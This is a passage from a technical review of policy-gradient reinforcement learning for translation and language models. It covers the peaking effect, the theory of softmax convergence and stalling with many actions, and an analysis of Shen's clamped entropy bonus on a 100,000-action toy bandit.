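| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Plain BLEU, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 | 79% |
| Plain BLEU, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 | 95% |
| MRT with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

The constant reward produced the most peaked cross-domain model but did not improve translation scores. Scores fell during that training, and the 20.35 in the table equals the score of the pretrained model. A step size ten times smaller prevented the drop but gained only 0.09 points. The average probability of the reference tokens rose by 0.095 under the plain BLEU reward and fell by 0.123 under the constant reward, which shows that peaking by itself had concentrated probability on the wrong tokens.

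Negative rewards made a large difference. Plain BLEU is never negative, so even a poor translation becomes more likely after the model samples it, just as a poor token does in the toy problem. Rescaling the rewards added almost one point to the cross-domain score, and subtracting a running average added almost two. MRT, which also compares samples with one another, added about 4.5. Ordinary supervised training on the references scored 29.38.

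Rescaling also gives the clearest evidence that the gains did not depend on peaking, because it improved the score while leaving the model about as peaked as before. However, every variant that improved the cross-domain score also made the model much more peaked. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since a model that learns which token is right should give it more probability. The experiments show that peaking is not sufficient for a gain and does not determine its size, but they do not rule out that peaking contributes a little.

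### Temperature and the low-ranked tokens

Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before sampling flattens the distribution, so the learner tries unlikely tokens more often. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks in the in-domain test, and that a baseline also helped. They took this as evidence that low-ranked tokens can rise. However, the in-domain score at a temperature of 1.2 was only 0.03 points above the pretrained model's. Choshen and colleagues had already allowed that training might lift tokens from very low to medium ranks, where their probabilities were still too small to affect the translation. Low-ranked tokens can therefore rise, but this result does not show that their rise improved the translations.

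In the cross-domain test, sampling more widely lowered the score, from 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8 to 21.58 at 1.2. Kiegeland and Kreutzer explain that the model had less knowledge of the new material, so reducing exploration helped.

Temperature can also change the policy when every token earns the same reward. Wang, Steeves and Liu prove that a constant positive reward sharpens a softmax policy, on average, if the learner samples at a temperature below 1 but computes its updates as if the temperature were 1. In the example with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 0.8 makes the learner sample A 87 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for every token and a step size of 0.1, A's logit then rises by an average of 0.0066 per update. At a temperature of 1.2, it falls by an average of 0.0058. Kiegeland and Kreutzer do not say whether their updates used the sampling temperature.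 If they did not, this mismatch would push peakedness in the direction they observed, and the two temperature runs would differ in more than exploration.

### Which conclusions survived

The cross-domain results refute the idea that reinforcement learning for translation works mainly by peaking. Informative rewards improved the score by up to 6.7 points, while constant rewards barely improved it. The toy problem could not settle this question, because it contains a single choice between fixed tokens and no measure of translation quality. The argument that peaking explained the gains was based on the constant-reward experiment in the full translation system.

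That experiment remains hard to reconcile with the reply. A constant reward raised the score by 0.41 points for Choshen and colleagues but by 0.01 in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's in-domain test. The size of the updates may be one reason. Choshen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.005, with a warm-up and later decay, whereas Kiegeland and Kreutzer used 0.00001 in that test. Their constant reward raised the probability of the most likely token by only 1 percent, so the test hardly examined how strong peaking would affect a model on in-domain text.

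The toy problem's account of the mechanism still holds. When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the learner reinforces whatever it samples, and the constant reward did make the cross-domain model more peaked. For a tabular softmax policy, it also follows from the gradient that improbable targets gain probability slowly. In their reply, Kiegeland and Kreutzer acknowledge a similar limit, noting that all their methods would fail from a random starting policy because it would never sample a translation with a reward above zero.

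It is less clear whether translation models improve only where they are nearly correct. The cross-domain model gained several points, but the published changes in rank come from the in-domain test. A model can translate a sentence badly overall and still be nearly correct at most tokens, so the cross-domain gains could have come from reference tokens that began in second or third place at many positions in a sentence. That would be consistent with the toy problem.

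The toy's numbers do not transfer directly to a translation system. The toy is too optimistic in that a run applied up to a million updates to one distribution, whereas a translation system seldom trains on the same beginning of the same sentence more than a handful of times. But shared weights let one update improve a translation model's choices in many similar sentences. Even a small step size can then move many logits at once, so the toy's minimum useful step size of 0.1 is no guide for a real network.

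The Jerusalem group studied shared weights in a later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022). Its toy problem had ten distinct actions with 400 copies of each, giving the policy 4,000 outputs. In every situation one distinct action was right, so 10 percent of the outputs were optimal. A good action was therefore easy to find, and the difficulty was learning that its copies were equally good. A network learned faster when all copies of an action started with the same output weights, and faster still when training left those weights fixed. When the fixed weights were random, the network failed to learn the task.

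They also tried smaller vocabularies in real translation from four languages into English. Reinforcement learning added an average of 1.2 BLEU points with 1,000 target tokens, compared with 0.3 with the usual 17,000 to 31,000. However, the small-vocabulary models started between 1.4 and 3.2 points lower, and even after reinforcement learning they scored below the large-vocabulary models without it. This supports the idea that many actions make reinforcement learning less effective, but the weaker models also had more room to improve.

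Another test kept the vocabulary at about 30,500 tokens and took the output weights from BERT, a language model that gives related words similar weights. With those weights fixed, the final scores were 1.5 points higher on average than with ordinary reinforcement learning. About 1.1 points of that advantage existed before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning added 0.65 points with the BERT weights and 0.22 without them.

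## Theory from 2019 to 2025: why softmax policy gradient stalls

In the simulation by Choshen and colleagues, a target token that started low in the ranking hardly moved in a million updates. Between 2019 and 2025, theorists worked out how long such delays can last and what causes them. Most of their results concern tabular softmax policies, first with exact gradients and then with sampled ones.

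### Escape from a rare start

Suppose one of K actions has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0 and equal probabilities. If the good action has probability p, the policy's average reward is also p. With a step size of η, one exact-gradient update raises the good action's logit by ηp(1 − p). Every other action has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1) and an advantage of −p, so its logit falls by ηp(1 − p)/(K − 1). The gap between the good logit and the others therefore widens by

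ηp(1 − p) × K/(K − 1).

A small increase in this gap raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. With many actions, K/(K − 1) is close to 1, so each update raises p by about

ηp²(1 − p)².

A small p therefore slows learning twice, since it shrinks the gradient and also limits how much probability a given rise in the logit adds. Treating the updates as continuous and solving for time gives the number of updates needed to go from p0 to 0.5:

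(1/η) × [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)].

For small p0 the first term dominates, so the escape takes about 1/(ηp0) updates. With a step size of 1, the escape takes about 108 updates from p0 = 0.01 and about 100,000 from p0 = 0.00001, the starting value for a uniform policy over 100,000 actions with one optimal action.

A plot of average reward would stay flat for almost all of that time and then jump, so an experimenter who stopped a little early would see no learning. In the second case, p is still only about 0.0001 after 90,000 updates, but the final rise from 0.1 to 0.5 takes only 13 updates.

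With exact gradients and a uniform start, the escape takes about K updates whether 1 or 15 of 100,000 actions are optimal. If m actions are optimal and equally likely, each has probability p/m, and their total probability p grows m times more slowly. But p0 is also m times larger, which cancels the slowdown. With sampling, the number of optimal actions does matter, because the first success arrives after K/m attempts on average and raises the logit of only one optimal action. Much of the effect of varying the number of optimal actions, as Shen's experiment does, therefore depends on sampling.

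If the gradient is exact, a larger step size shortens the escape proportionally. But when the gradient is estimated from sampled attempts, no step size can shorten the wait for the first success.

### Convergence rates with exact gradients

Once p passes 0.5, the factor (1 − p)² slows learning in the same way. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 takes another 108 updates, and from then on 1 − p shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

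Mei and colleagues proved that this holds for any bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and a single best action. With a step size of 0.4, the shortfall after t updates is at most of order

1/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If the policy starts uniform, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. They also proved that the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions, so exact softmax policy gradient cannot converge faster than 1/t.

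With 100,000 actions, the upper bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.5 only after 100 billion updates. In the example with one good action, about 250,000 updates are enough at the same step size. The bound covers the worst possible rewards, so it is a poor guide to how long a particular toy problem will take.

The constant c can also be much smaller than the starting probability, because the best action may lose ground first. For three actions with rewards r1 > r2 > r3, Mei and colleagues showed that the best action's probability reaches its lowest point no later than the moment when it is

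(r2 − r3) / (2(r1 − r2))

times as likely as the worst action. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, this ratio is 4. If the second-best action earned 0.99 instead of 0.9, the ratio would be 44.5. A nearly optimal alternative can therefore prolong the period in which the best action loses probability. For more than three actions, they found c difficult to characterise.

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) credits another 2020 paper by Mei's group with identifying these two problems, known as "damping" (slow convergence) and the "gravity well" (sensitivity to the starting point). The group proposed replacing the softmax with the escort transform.

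An entropy bonus changes the rate from 1/t to an exponential one. Mei and colleagues proved that each update multiplies the distance from the bonus's own optimum by at most

1 − ηλ × (the smallest probability of any action),

provided that ηλ is at most 1. Exponential convergence need not be fast, however. With 100,000 actions, the smallest probability cannot exceed 0.00001, so the guarantee needs at least 69,000 updates to halve the distance. The optimum it approaches is also not the best policy, a bias that Shen later bounded.

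The bonus can still correct a poor initial policy. Mei and colleagues suggest using it until the best action is at least as likely as every other, and then switching it off. From that point c is at least 1/K, whatever the initial policy was. The first stage takes on the order of e^(1/λ) updates, or about 22,000 for λ = 0.1, times a logarithmic factor. Its exact length depends on Δ, which is unknown during training. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier used a different regulariser, and the number of updates their method requires grows with the square of the number of actions, according to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023).

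### Few actions and many steps

A policy can stall just as badly with two or three actions if the problem has many steps. In a combination lock with 17 binary choices and a reward of 1 at the end, a policy that assigns probability q to the correct action at every step has an expected reward of q^17. The exact gradient for each correct logit is q^17 × (1 − q), or 0.0000038 at q = 0.5. With a step size of 1, the policy needs about 18,000 updates to escape this plateau, and each additional choice nearly doubles that number. A one-step problem with the same initial chance of success would take about 131,000 updates, because it has only one correct logit to raise instead of 17.

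Agarwal and colleagues gave a general version of this problem in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, using a chain on which the average reward hardly responds to changes in the policy, so the gradient nearly vanishes far from the optimum. Training adjusts the action probabilities directly, without a softmax. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that the flat regions arise under particular distributions of starting states. If episodes could also begin near the end of the chain, the learner would find the reward easily and could then improve its policy at the earlier states.

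Li and colleagues showed that varied starting states are not always enough. In their construction, episodes start in every state with equal probability, the initial policy is uniform, the gradient is exact, and no state has more than three actions. The initial probability of the right action is therefore at least one third everywhere. Even so, bringing the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least on the order of

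(1/η) × |S|^(2^(C/(1 − γ)))

updates. Here |S| is the number of states, C is an unspecified positive constant, and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter.

The delay builds up along a chain of key states. The first two each need at least |S|/η updates. After that, each key state needs at least on the order of T^1.5 updates, where T is the number needed by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if the first two states took 1,000 updates each, each state in the next three pairs would take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The escape calculation suggests that such delays can compound because, while the policy still chooses badly in the rest of the chain, an action that will eventually be best can look worse than its alternatives and lose probability.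 The longer this lasts, the smaller its probability becomes, and the longer it takes to recover.

The construction needs a large number of states but not a large action set. Li and colleagues require at least a constant times (1 − γ)^−6 states, which is about 244 million times that constant at γ = 0.96. A one-step bandit has no chain of states, so it cannot reproduce this kind of stalling however many actions it has.

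### Early commitment under sampling

Li and colleagues contrast these delays with natural policy gradient, for which the number of updates needed with exact gradients does not depend on the number of states or actions. In the one-step example, natural policy gradient divides each action's gradient by its probability, so the gap between the good action's logit and the others grows by η at every update, whatever p is. With a step size of 1, the good action's probability would rise from 0.00001 to 0.5 in 12 updates instead of 100,000.

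Sampling reverses this ranking because natural policy gradient can then settle permanently on a worse action, as Chung and colleagues proved. *Small Steps No More* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary softmax policy gradient avoids this because each update to a sampled action contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as the action becomes more likely.

A case with two actions shows how strong this protection is. If a learner with no baseline samples only the worse action, whose reward is 1, the other action's probability after t samples is about 1/(2ηt), where η is the step size. The sum of these probabilities over all t is infinite, so the learner is certain to try the other action eventually, but the wait can be very long. If it has sampled only the worse action in its first 1,000 trials, the chance that it still hasn't tried the other by the millionth is 3 percent with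 η = 1 and about 50 percent with η = 5.

A baseline b changes the reward in this calculation from 1 to 1 − b. With b = −1, the policy commits to the worse action as quickly as if the step size had doubled. With b = 1, it stops committing, and with b above 1, each further sample of that action makes it less likely. This fits the bandit experiments by Chung and colleagues, in which low baselines caused some runs to settle on a worse arm. With a good enough baseline, even natural policy gradient can converge. In *Does Stochastic Gradient Really Succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that it does so at a rate of 1/T over T trials with an oracle baseline, which uses information the learner would not normally have.

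Noisy rewards can also cause early commitment. Baudry and colleagues consider a best action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise, while every other action always gives 0. In a quarter of runs, the first try of the best action gives −1. With two actions and a step size of 10, this cuts the action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.00005, and the learner needs about 22,000 more trials on average before it tries that action again.

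Softmax policy gradient cannot commit early to a suboptimal action in the simplest sparse problem, where optimal actions always earn 1, all others always earn 0, and training uses no baseline or entropy bonus. Only successes change the policy in that case. Early commitment requires noisy rewards, partial credit or a badly chosen baseline, and a toy problem with any of these features tests something other than the search for a rare action.

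### The cliff of overcommitment

Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, measured how the step size affects commitment in a small two-dimensional square with two goals. The nearer goal gives a reward of 1 and the farther one gives 10, while each step subtracts 0.01. The discrete version has nine actions, which are moving in one of eight directions or standing still. The learner used REINFORCE for up to 2,000 iterations, or 100,000 episodes, with 800 step sizes drawn at random between 10^−8 and 10,000.

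Training with step sizes below the best one took longer but usually found a nearly optimal policy, whereas increasing the step size beyond it made training time rise steeply and the chance of success fall. The fastest step sizes were close to the edge of the range where runs began to fail, or slightly inside it. Tuning for speed on one problem can therefore select a step size that fails on a similar one.

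Larger steps reduced the policy's entropy faster, and the runs that went a long time without success all had low entropy. Jordan and colleagues considered whether large steps had overshot and damaged the policy. However, reward also dropped suddenly in successful runs, and those runs could recover if their entropy remained high enough. Failed runs stayed on a plateau.

Low entropy alone does not distinguish failure from success, since a policy that has committed to the better goal is also nearly deterministic. Entropy also fell quickly in some successful runs, which can happen when the policy favours the better goal first. The outcome seems to depend on whether the policy commits before it has learned to reach the better goal. This does not explain every failure, because some neural-network policies failed even with small step sizes.

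The same cliff appeared with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy change. Jordan and colleagues ran PPO with entropy coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the coefficient affected how the final entropy depended on the step size.

### Convergence in the limit and results within a budget

The cliff seems to contradict the main theorem of *Small Steps No More*, that softmax policy gradient in a bandit converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size. The first part of the proof shows that the learner cannot sample a single action forever, for the reason given in the two-action example. The second part shows that updates to the actions it keeps sampling eventually follow the direction of the exact gradient, which favours the best one.

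The theorem applies only as the number of trials goes to infinity. Baudry and colleagues use a deliberately bad learner to show how weak such a guarantee can be. It tries each action once, then plays the one with the best average so far, except that on trial t it explores at random with probability 1/(t ln t). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the learner eventually finds the best action. Yet between trial 1,000 and trial 1,000,000, it explores only 0.7 times on average.

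Softmax policy gradient explores more than this, but its failures can also last longer than any realistic experiment. Baudry and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on a problem with two actions, whose noisy rewards averaged 0.1 and 0. The table shows the share of runs that had lost more reward than choosing at random would lose on average.

| Step size | After 5,000 trials | After 10,000 trials | After 20,000 trials |
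|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Failures fall in every row as training continues, as the theorem implies. But at a step size of 0.5, four times as much training removes less than a quarter of them. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that on hard problems failure declines as T^(−Δ/η), where Δ is the difference in average reward, here 0.1. That formula fits the lower rows well. If it continues to hold, training with a step size of 0.5 would take about 18 billion trials to reduce failures to 1 percent.

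They also proved that this division is sharp for two actions. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T when the step size is slightly below Δ, but on some problems it grows as a power of T when the step size is slightly above Δ, and at five times Δ the power is about 0.8. A safe step size therefore depends on Δ, a difference in reward that the learner does not know in advance.

### Does a large action set require smaller steps?

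For K actions, Baudry and colleagues proved that logarithmic regret on every problem with a given Δ requires a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. They attribute this to the best action's logit, which changes in the same way whether the action competes with one alternative or with a mixture of many identical ones. The policy therefore commits at the same speed in both cases, although there are far more actions to explore in the second. In a test with ten actions and a step size of 0.5, about 30 percent of runs failed, forming a group clearly separate from the rest.

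The earlier analysis in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) required an even smaller step size, of order Δ²/K^1.5. With 100,000 actions, that is at most about 0.00000003, ignoring constant factors. Baudry and colleagues found a flaw in that paper's proof of logarithmic regret. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) judges that the corrected argument probably still gives regret that grows only as a power of the logarithm.

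Lattimore's analysis also shows that if the experimenter fixes the number of trials T in advance, the step size can depend mainly on the differences in reward and only logarithmically on the number of actions K, rather than shrinking as 1/K. The 1/K requirement still holds for regret as T goes to infinity with a constant step size.

The same analysis allows several actions to have equal rewards, whereas *Small Steps No More* assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. A sparse toy problem with ten actions worth 1 and 99,990 worth 0 violates this assumption, although Mei, Dai and colleagues expect their theorem to hold without it. Their algorithm also has no baseline. The theorem still covers a constant baseline, which only shifts every reward, but it doesn't cover the changing group mean in GRPO.

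For rewards of 1 and 0, 100,000 actions and a million trials, Lattimore's theorem requires a step size of at most 0.0003. Its regret bound is then about 48 billion, leaving out a constant factor, although regret over a million trials cannot exceed a million. The bound becomes informative only after more than 100 billion trials, so the theorem applies to the toy problem but gives no useful bound for an experiment of ordinary length.

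Extra actions can also make the policy commit to a nearly optimal action. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a problem in which one action has an average reward of 1, another has 1 − Δ, and all others have 0. While the poor actions still hold much of the probability, both good actions have rewards far above the policy's average. The logit of whichever good action is more likely rises faster, so small early differences between the two logits grow. The random part of that difference is proportional to √η, where η is the learning rate, and the part due to the better reward is proportional to Δ. If η is well above Δ², chance largely decides which of the two actions the policy commits to.

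With Δ = 0.01, this means that a step size well above 0.0001 can be too large. The result requires the number of poor actions to grow only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so a few dozen could be enough, and a toy problem has thousands. Lattimore proved the result for a continuous-time approximation and found the same behaviour in simulations of the ordinary algorithm. The action the policy settles on is worth only 0.01 less than the best, so a plot of average reward would hardly show the loss.

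### When even the limit guarantee fails

These convergence guarantees assume that training can adjust each action's logit separately. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies policies in which actions share weights. Each action has a short list of fixed numbers, called features. Its logit is a weighted sum of these features, and training changes only the weights.

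In one example from Lin and colleagues, four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and each action has two features. With one assignment of features, training with the exact gradient reaches the best action from every starting point. When the second and third actions swap features, training from some starting points gets stuck at the action worth 8. Every small change in the weights there moves probability towards actions worth 6 or 7, so following the gradient cannot lead to the action worth 9.

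Lin and colleagues traced the difference to whether some weighted sum of the features can rank all the actions by reward, which is possible with the first assignment but not the second. Such a ranking does not guarantee that training succeeds. In another example, a weighted sum reproduced the rewards exactly, but training still failed from some starting points. They proved that, under additional conditions on the features, sampled training converges for any constant step size, as in the tabular case.

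A language model shares weights in a far more complicated way, and its features change during training. Nobody has shown that language models meet conditions like these, so there is no guarantee that a stalled one would eventually start improving again with more training.

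## September 2025: 100,000 actions with one to fifteen optimal

By 2025 the entropy bonus had good theoretical support. Mei and colleagues had proved that it speeds up convergence and can help a softmax policy recover from a poor start. In language-model training, however, it seemed to do very little. In September 2025 Shen, a researcher at the Chinese company Ant Group, proposed a reason, in work presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Shen argued that the bonus's pull towards a uniform policy does more harm when there are very many actions and hardly any of them are optimal.

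### The puzzle

Entropy bonuses are common in methods that learn to play games or control robots, such as A3C, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), and Shen cites large gains from the bonus in those fields. In Shen's own language-model experiments, adding the ordinary bonus to GRPO brought only small gains. Shen also cites Cui and colleagues, who varied the bonus's coefficient on some mathematics tasks and saw no change in validation accuracy.

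Shen attributes the difference to scale. Games and classic control tasks typically involve hundreds of actions and hundreds of steps, whereas a language model chooses among a hundred thousand or more tokens at every step.

Results in robotics are more mixed than this contrast suggests. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) compares SAC, which builds entropy into its objective, with PPO on a quadrotor that must follow a path. With simplified flight dynamics, SAC quickly learned a stable controller. With more realistic dynamics, it always failed, while PPO could succeed from the same starting point. The paper argues that the task requires precise actions at a series of critical moments, and that rewarding randomness works against precision. Entropy can therefore do harm even without a huge vocabulary, when few of the available actions are good enough.

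### Two bounds on the lost reward

Shen's theory consists of two propositions about tabular softmax policies. Both bound the shortfall, which is how much less reward a policy earns than an optimal one.

Proposition 1 covers training without a bonus. Its first part bounds the length of the gradient by twice the policy's entropy, so when entropy collapses, the gradient becomes small and learning nearly stops. The gradient can also be small when entropy is high. Shen's toy problem starts with an entropy of about 11.0, close to the maximum of 11.5, and a gradient of length at most about 0.0002.

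The second part of the proposition deals with how good the final policy is. If the gradient's length is at most ε, the shortfall on a given prompt is at most

ε/C, where C = (probability of the likeliest optimal response) / (√H × number of training prompts).

H is the maximum length of a response in tokens. In a one-step problem with a single prompt, C is the probability of the most likely optimal action. If that probability is small, a small gradient guarantees little about how close the policy is to optimal. Shen notes that a strong initial model or a large batch can keep C away from zero. The theory therefore includes the difficulty of finding a rare optimal action even before a bonus is added.

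Proposition 2 adds a bonus with coefficient λ. If the gradient of the combined objective has a length of at most ε, the shortfall is at most

ε²/(2λC_λ) + λ × H × log(|A|/|A*|^(1/H)).

The second term is the bias, an allowance for the reward that training may give up in exchange for randomness. It equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of all possible responses to optimal ones. |A| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. |A*| is the number of optimal whole responses, and the power 1/H converts it into an equivalent number of good tokens per step. For example, if a response has two tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and four of the 10,000 possible responses are optimal, that is equivalent to two good tokens per step. λ is then multiplied by 2 × log(100/2) = 7.8, which is the same as log(10,000/4).

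The most random optimal policy chooses uniformly among the optimal responses and has entropy log|A*|. No policy can have entropy above H log|A|, the entropy of a uniform choice among all responses. Giving up optimality can therefore increase the entropy bonus by at most λ times the difference between these two entropies. The last line of Shen's published derivation has the wrong sign before this term, but the stated bound is correct. The bound is loose because it assumes that the trained policy is as random as possible.

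The bias term can become very large for long responses. One of Shen's language-model runs used a coefficient of 0.002 and allowed 3,072 tokens. If the bonus sums the entropy over all those tokens, as in the proposition, a vocabulary of 100,000 gives H log|A| × λ = 71, before the subtraction for optimal responses. The reward for a correct answer is at most 1, so a bound this large does not rule out any outcome.

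The first term also depends on the number of actions, much more steeply than the bias term does. The constant C_λ contains the square of the smallest probability the policy gives to any action. With 100,000 actions and one step, C_λ is at most 10^−10, even for a uniform policy. With λ = 0.0007, the first term falls below 0.01 only when the gradient is shorter than about 0.00000004. Going from 100 actions to 100,000, with one of them optimal, multiplies the logarithm in the bias term by 2.5 but cuts the largest possible C_λ by a factor of a million. Shen's discussion concentrates on the bias and treats the first term as a benefit of the bonus when C_λ stays away from zero, which it cannot do with this many actions.

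### The test

Shen's toy problem has 100,000 actions and H = 1, so it is a bandit. Its four versions have 15, 10, 5 and 1 optimal actions, which earn a reward of 1. Another 500 actions are suboptimal and earn 0.2, and the rest earn 0. The policy is a tabular softmax with 100,000 logits. Each update uses a batch of 64 samples and a learning rate of 0.02, and the published curves are averages over 20 runs.

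To imitate a pretrained model, Shen drew the initial logits of the optimal actions and of "500 other random actions" from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. All other logits came from one with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. The description does not specify whether the 500 favoured actions are the same 500 that earn 0.2. If Shen chose the two sets independently, the expected overlap would be two or three actions.

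This head start is small. An average favoured action is 2.7 times as likely as an average ordinary one, and the policy is about as random as choosing uniformly among 60,000 actions. The translation model whose logits Choshen and colleagues used was about as random as choosing uniformly among 20. Shen's starting policy is therefore much closer to an untrained learner's than to a trained language model's.

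Shen compared training with no bonus, with the ordinary entropy bonus, and with a modified "clamped" bonus. Shen chose the settings by grid search, trying a set of values and keeping the best. The ordinary bonus had a coefficient of 0.0005 for 15, 10 and 5 optimal actions and 0.0007 for one. The clamped bonus had a coefficient of 0.0008 throughout.

The ordinary bonus did better than no bonus with 15 and 10 optimal actions, but offered no gain with one. Shen's text is inconsistent about the version with five. One passage says that the gain disappears with "fewer than 5" optimal actions, which among the tested versions could only mean one. A later passage about the same figure says that with five or fewer, the clamped bonus helps and the ordinary bonus does not. The later passage states its range explicitly, so the change probably lies between 10 and five. The description accompanying Ant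 Group's *AEnt*, the published code for the method, reports the same trend but gives no threshold.

### What clamping does

The ordinary bonus rewards spreading probability over all 100,000 actions, nearly all of them worthless. The clamped bonus counts only the policy's most likely actions. At each update, the algorithm ranks the actions by logit, drops a fixed share from the bottom, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and calculates the entropy of that smaller distribution. The policy can still choose a dropped action, but the bonus has no effect on its logit. Shen reasons that a pretrained model already ranks most bad tokens at the bottom.

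In the language-model experiments, Shen dropped between a quarter and a third of the vocabulary and also adjusted the coefficient during training. This method, called AEnt, scored higher on average than GRPO with or without the ordinary bonus. The toy version drops a much larger share of the actions. The first three columns of the table give Shen's settings and the number of actions they leave. Shen does not report the last column, which follows from the distribution of the starting logits.

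| Optimal actions | Share dropped | Actions kept | Chance that at least one optimal action is kept at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98% | 2,000 | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 2,000 | 79% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 1,500 | 47% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 300 | 4% |

With a single optimal action, the clamped bonus initially excludes that action in about 24 out of 25 runs, so in those runs it cannot have helped by making the optimal action more likely from the start. The set of kept actions changes during training, so the optimal action can enter it after some successful samples have raised its logit. Until then, the clamped bonus can help only indirectly, for example by keeping one of the most likely actions from becoming much more probable than the others.

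Shen offers no theoretical analysis of the clamped bonus. The comparison also favors the clamped bonus, because the grid search could tune both its coefficient and the share of actions dropped, while the ordinary bonus has only a coefficient to tune.

### How rarely the learner sees an optimal action

Shen gives no waiting times for the test, but they follow from the settings. The exponential of a logit averages 4.48 for favoured actions and 1.65 for ordinary ones. The exponentials for all 100,000 actions add up to about 166,000. A single optimal action therefore starts with an average probability of 4.48/166,000, or 0.000027. A batch of 64 has a 0.17 percent chance of containing it, and at that rate the first sample takes about 580 batches. Fifteen optimal actions have a combined probability of 0.0004, which reduces the wait to about 39 batches.

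| Optimal actions | Average chance per sample | Batches to the first optimal sample | Runs with an optimal sample in 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00040 | 39 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.00027 | 58 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.00013 | 116 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.000027 | 580 | 14% |

These figures assume that the policy stays as it was at the start. The wait of 580 batches is too short for a typical run, because a few runs with a high starting logit raise the average probability. In the median run, the lone optimal action has a probability of 0.000016 and the expected wait is about 960 batches. Averaged over all starting logits, the wait is about 1,580 batches, almost the same as for a uniform policy. After 1,000 batches, 37 percent of runs would still not have sampled the optimal action. With fifteen optimal actions, variation in the starting logits matters much less, and the wait averaged over them is about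 43 batches.

Meanwhile the learner keeps sampling actions worth 0.2. If these are the 500 favoured actions, a batch contains 0.86 of them on average, and with only one optimal action, the learner draws about 500 such samples before its first optimal one. If they are ordinary actions, one appears about every three batches, which gives about 180 samples in the same period. With fifteen optimal actions, the learner draws 33 samples worth 0.2 for each optimal sample in the first case and 12 in the second.

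The ordinary bonus does not make a lone optimal action easier to find, since a uniform policy would lengthen the wait to find it from 580 batches to 1,563. Its immediate effect is close to neutral. An entropy bonus raises the logits of actions with probability below e^−H, where H is the policy's entropy, and lowers the logits of all others. At the start of Shen's test, this threshold is 0.0000166 and the median probability of a lone optimal action is 0.0000163, so the bonus initially lowers that action's logit in about half of all runs.

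### Is the bias large enough?

Shen presents the test as a demonstration of the bias in Proposition 2 but does not calculate the bias for the settings used. With H = 1, the bias term is λ log(|A|/|A*|). This is 0.0005 × 8.8 = 0.0044 for fifteen optimal actions, 0.0046 for ten, 0.0050 for five, and 0.0081 for one, where λ is also higher.

These amounts are small next to the rewards. A run that settles on a 0.2 action gets 0.8 less reward than one that finds an optimal action. If one of the 20 runs switched outcomes, the average would move by 0.04, about five times the largest bias term. The bias term grows by 0.0003 between ten and five optimal actions, where the advantage of the bonus seems to disappear.

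The true bias at the optimum is smaller still. With one optimal action and a coefficient of λ = 0.0007, Mei and colleagues' formula for the policy that maximises reward plus bonus gives a probability below 10^−490 of choosing a non-optimal action. The optimal action's probability would fall to one half only if λ were about 0.087, more than 120 times larger. The runs with the bonus were therefore not held back by an objective that favoured a noticeably worse final policy.

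The grid search results don't fit the bias account well either. If bias were the main harm, and rarer optimal actions made it worse, the best coefficient should fall as optimal actions become rarer. But the search selected a higher coefficient for a single optimal action. This is weak evidence, because the search may have picked that coefficient by chance if all the coefficients make little difference.

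Clamping could not have recovered much reward by reducing the bias. If the only optimal action were among the 300 included in the bonus, the same formula with a coefficient of 0.0008 would give a term of 0.0046 instead of 0.0081. The difference of 0.0035 is less than a tenth of what one more successful run would add.

Shen also argues that pulling every action towards a probability of 1/|A| brings little benefit when |A| is huge, because most of the pull goes to worthless tokens. The calculations above do not refute this claim, which is about how training proceeds and does not depend on the final policy. However, this effect is different from the bias in Proposition 2, and the logarithm in that proposition does not measure it.

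### An account based on samples

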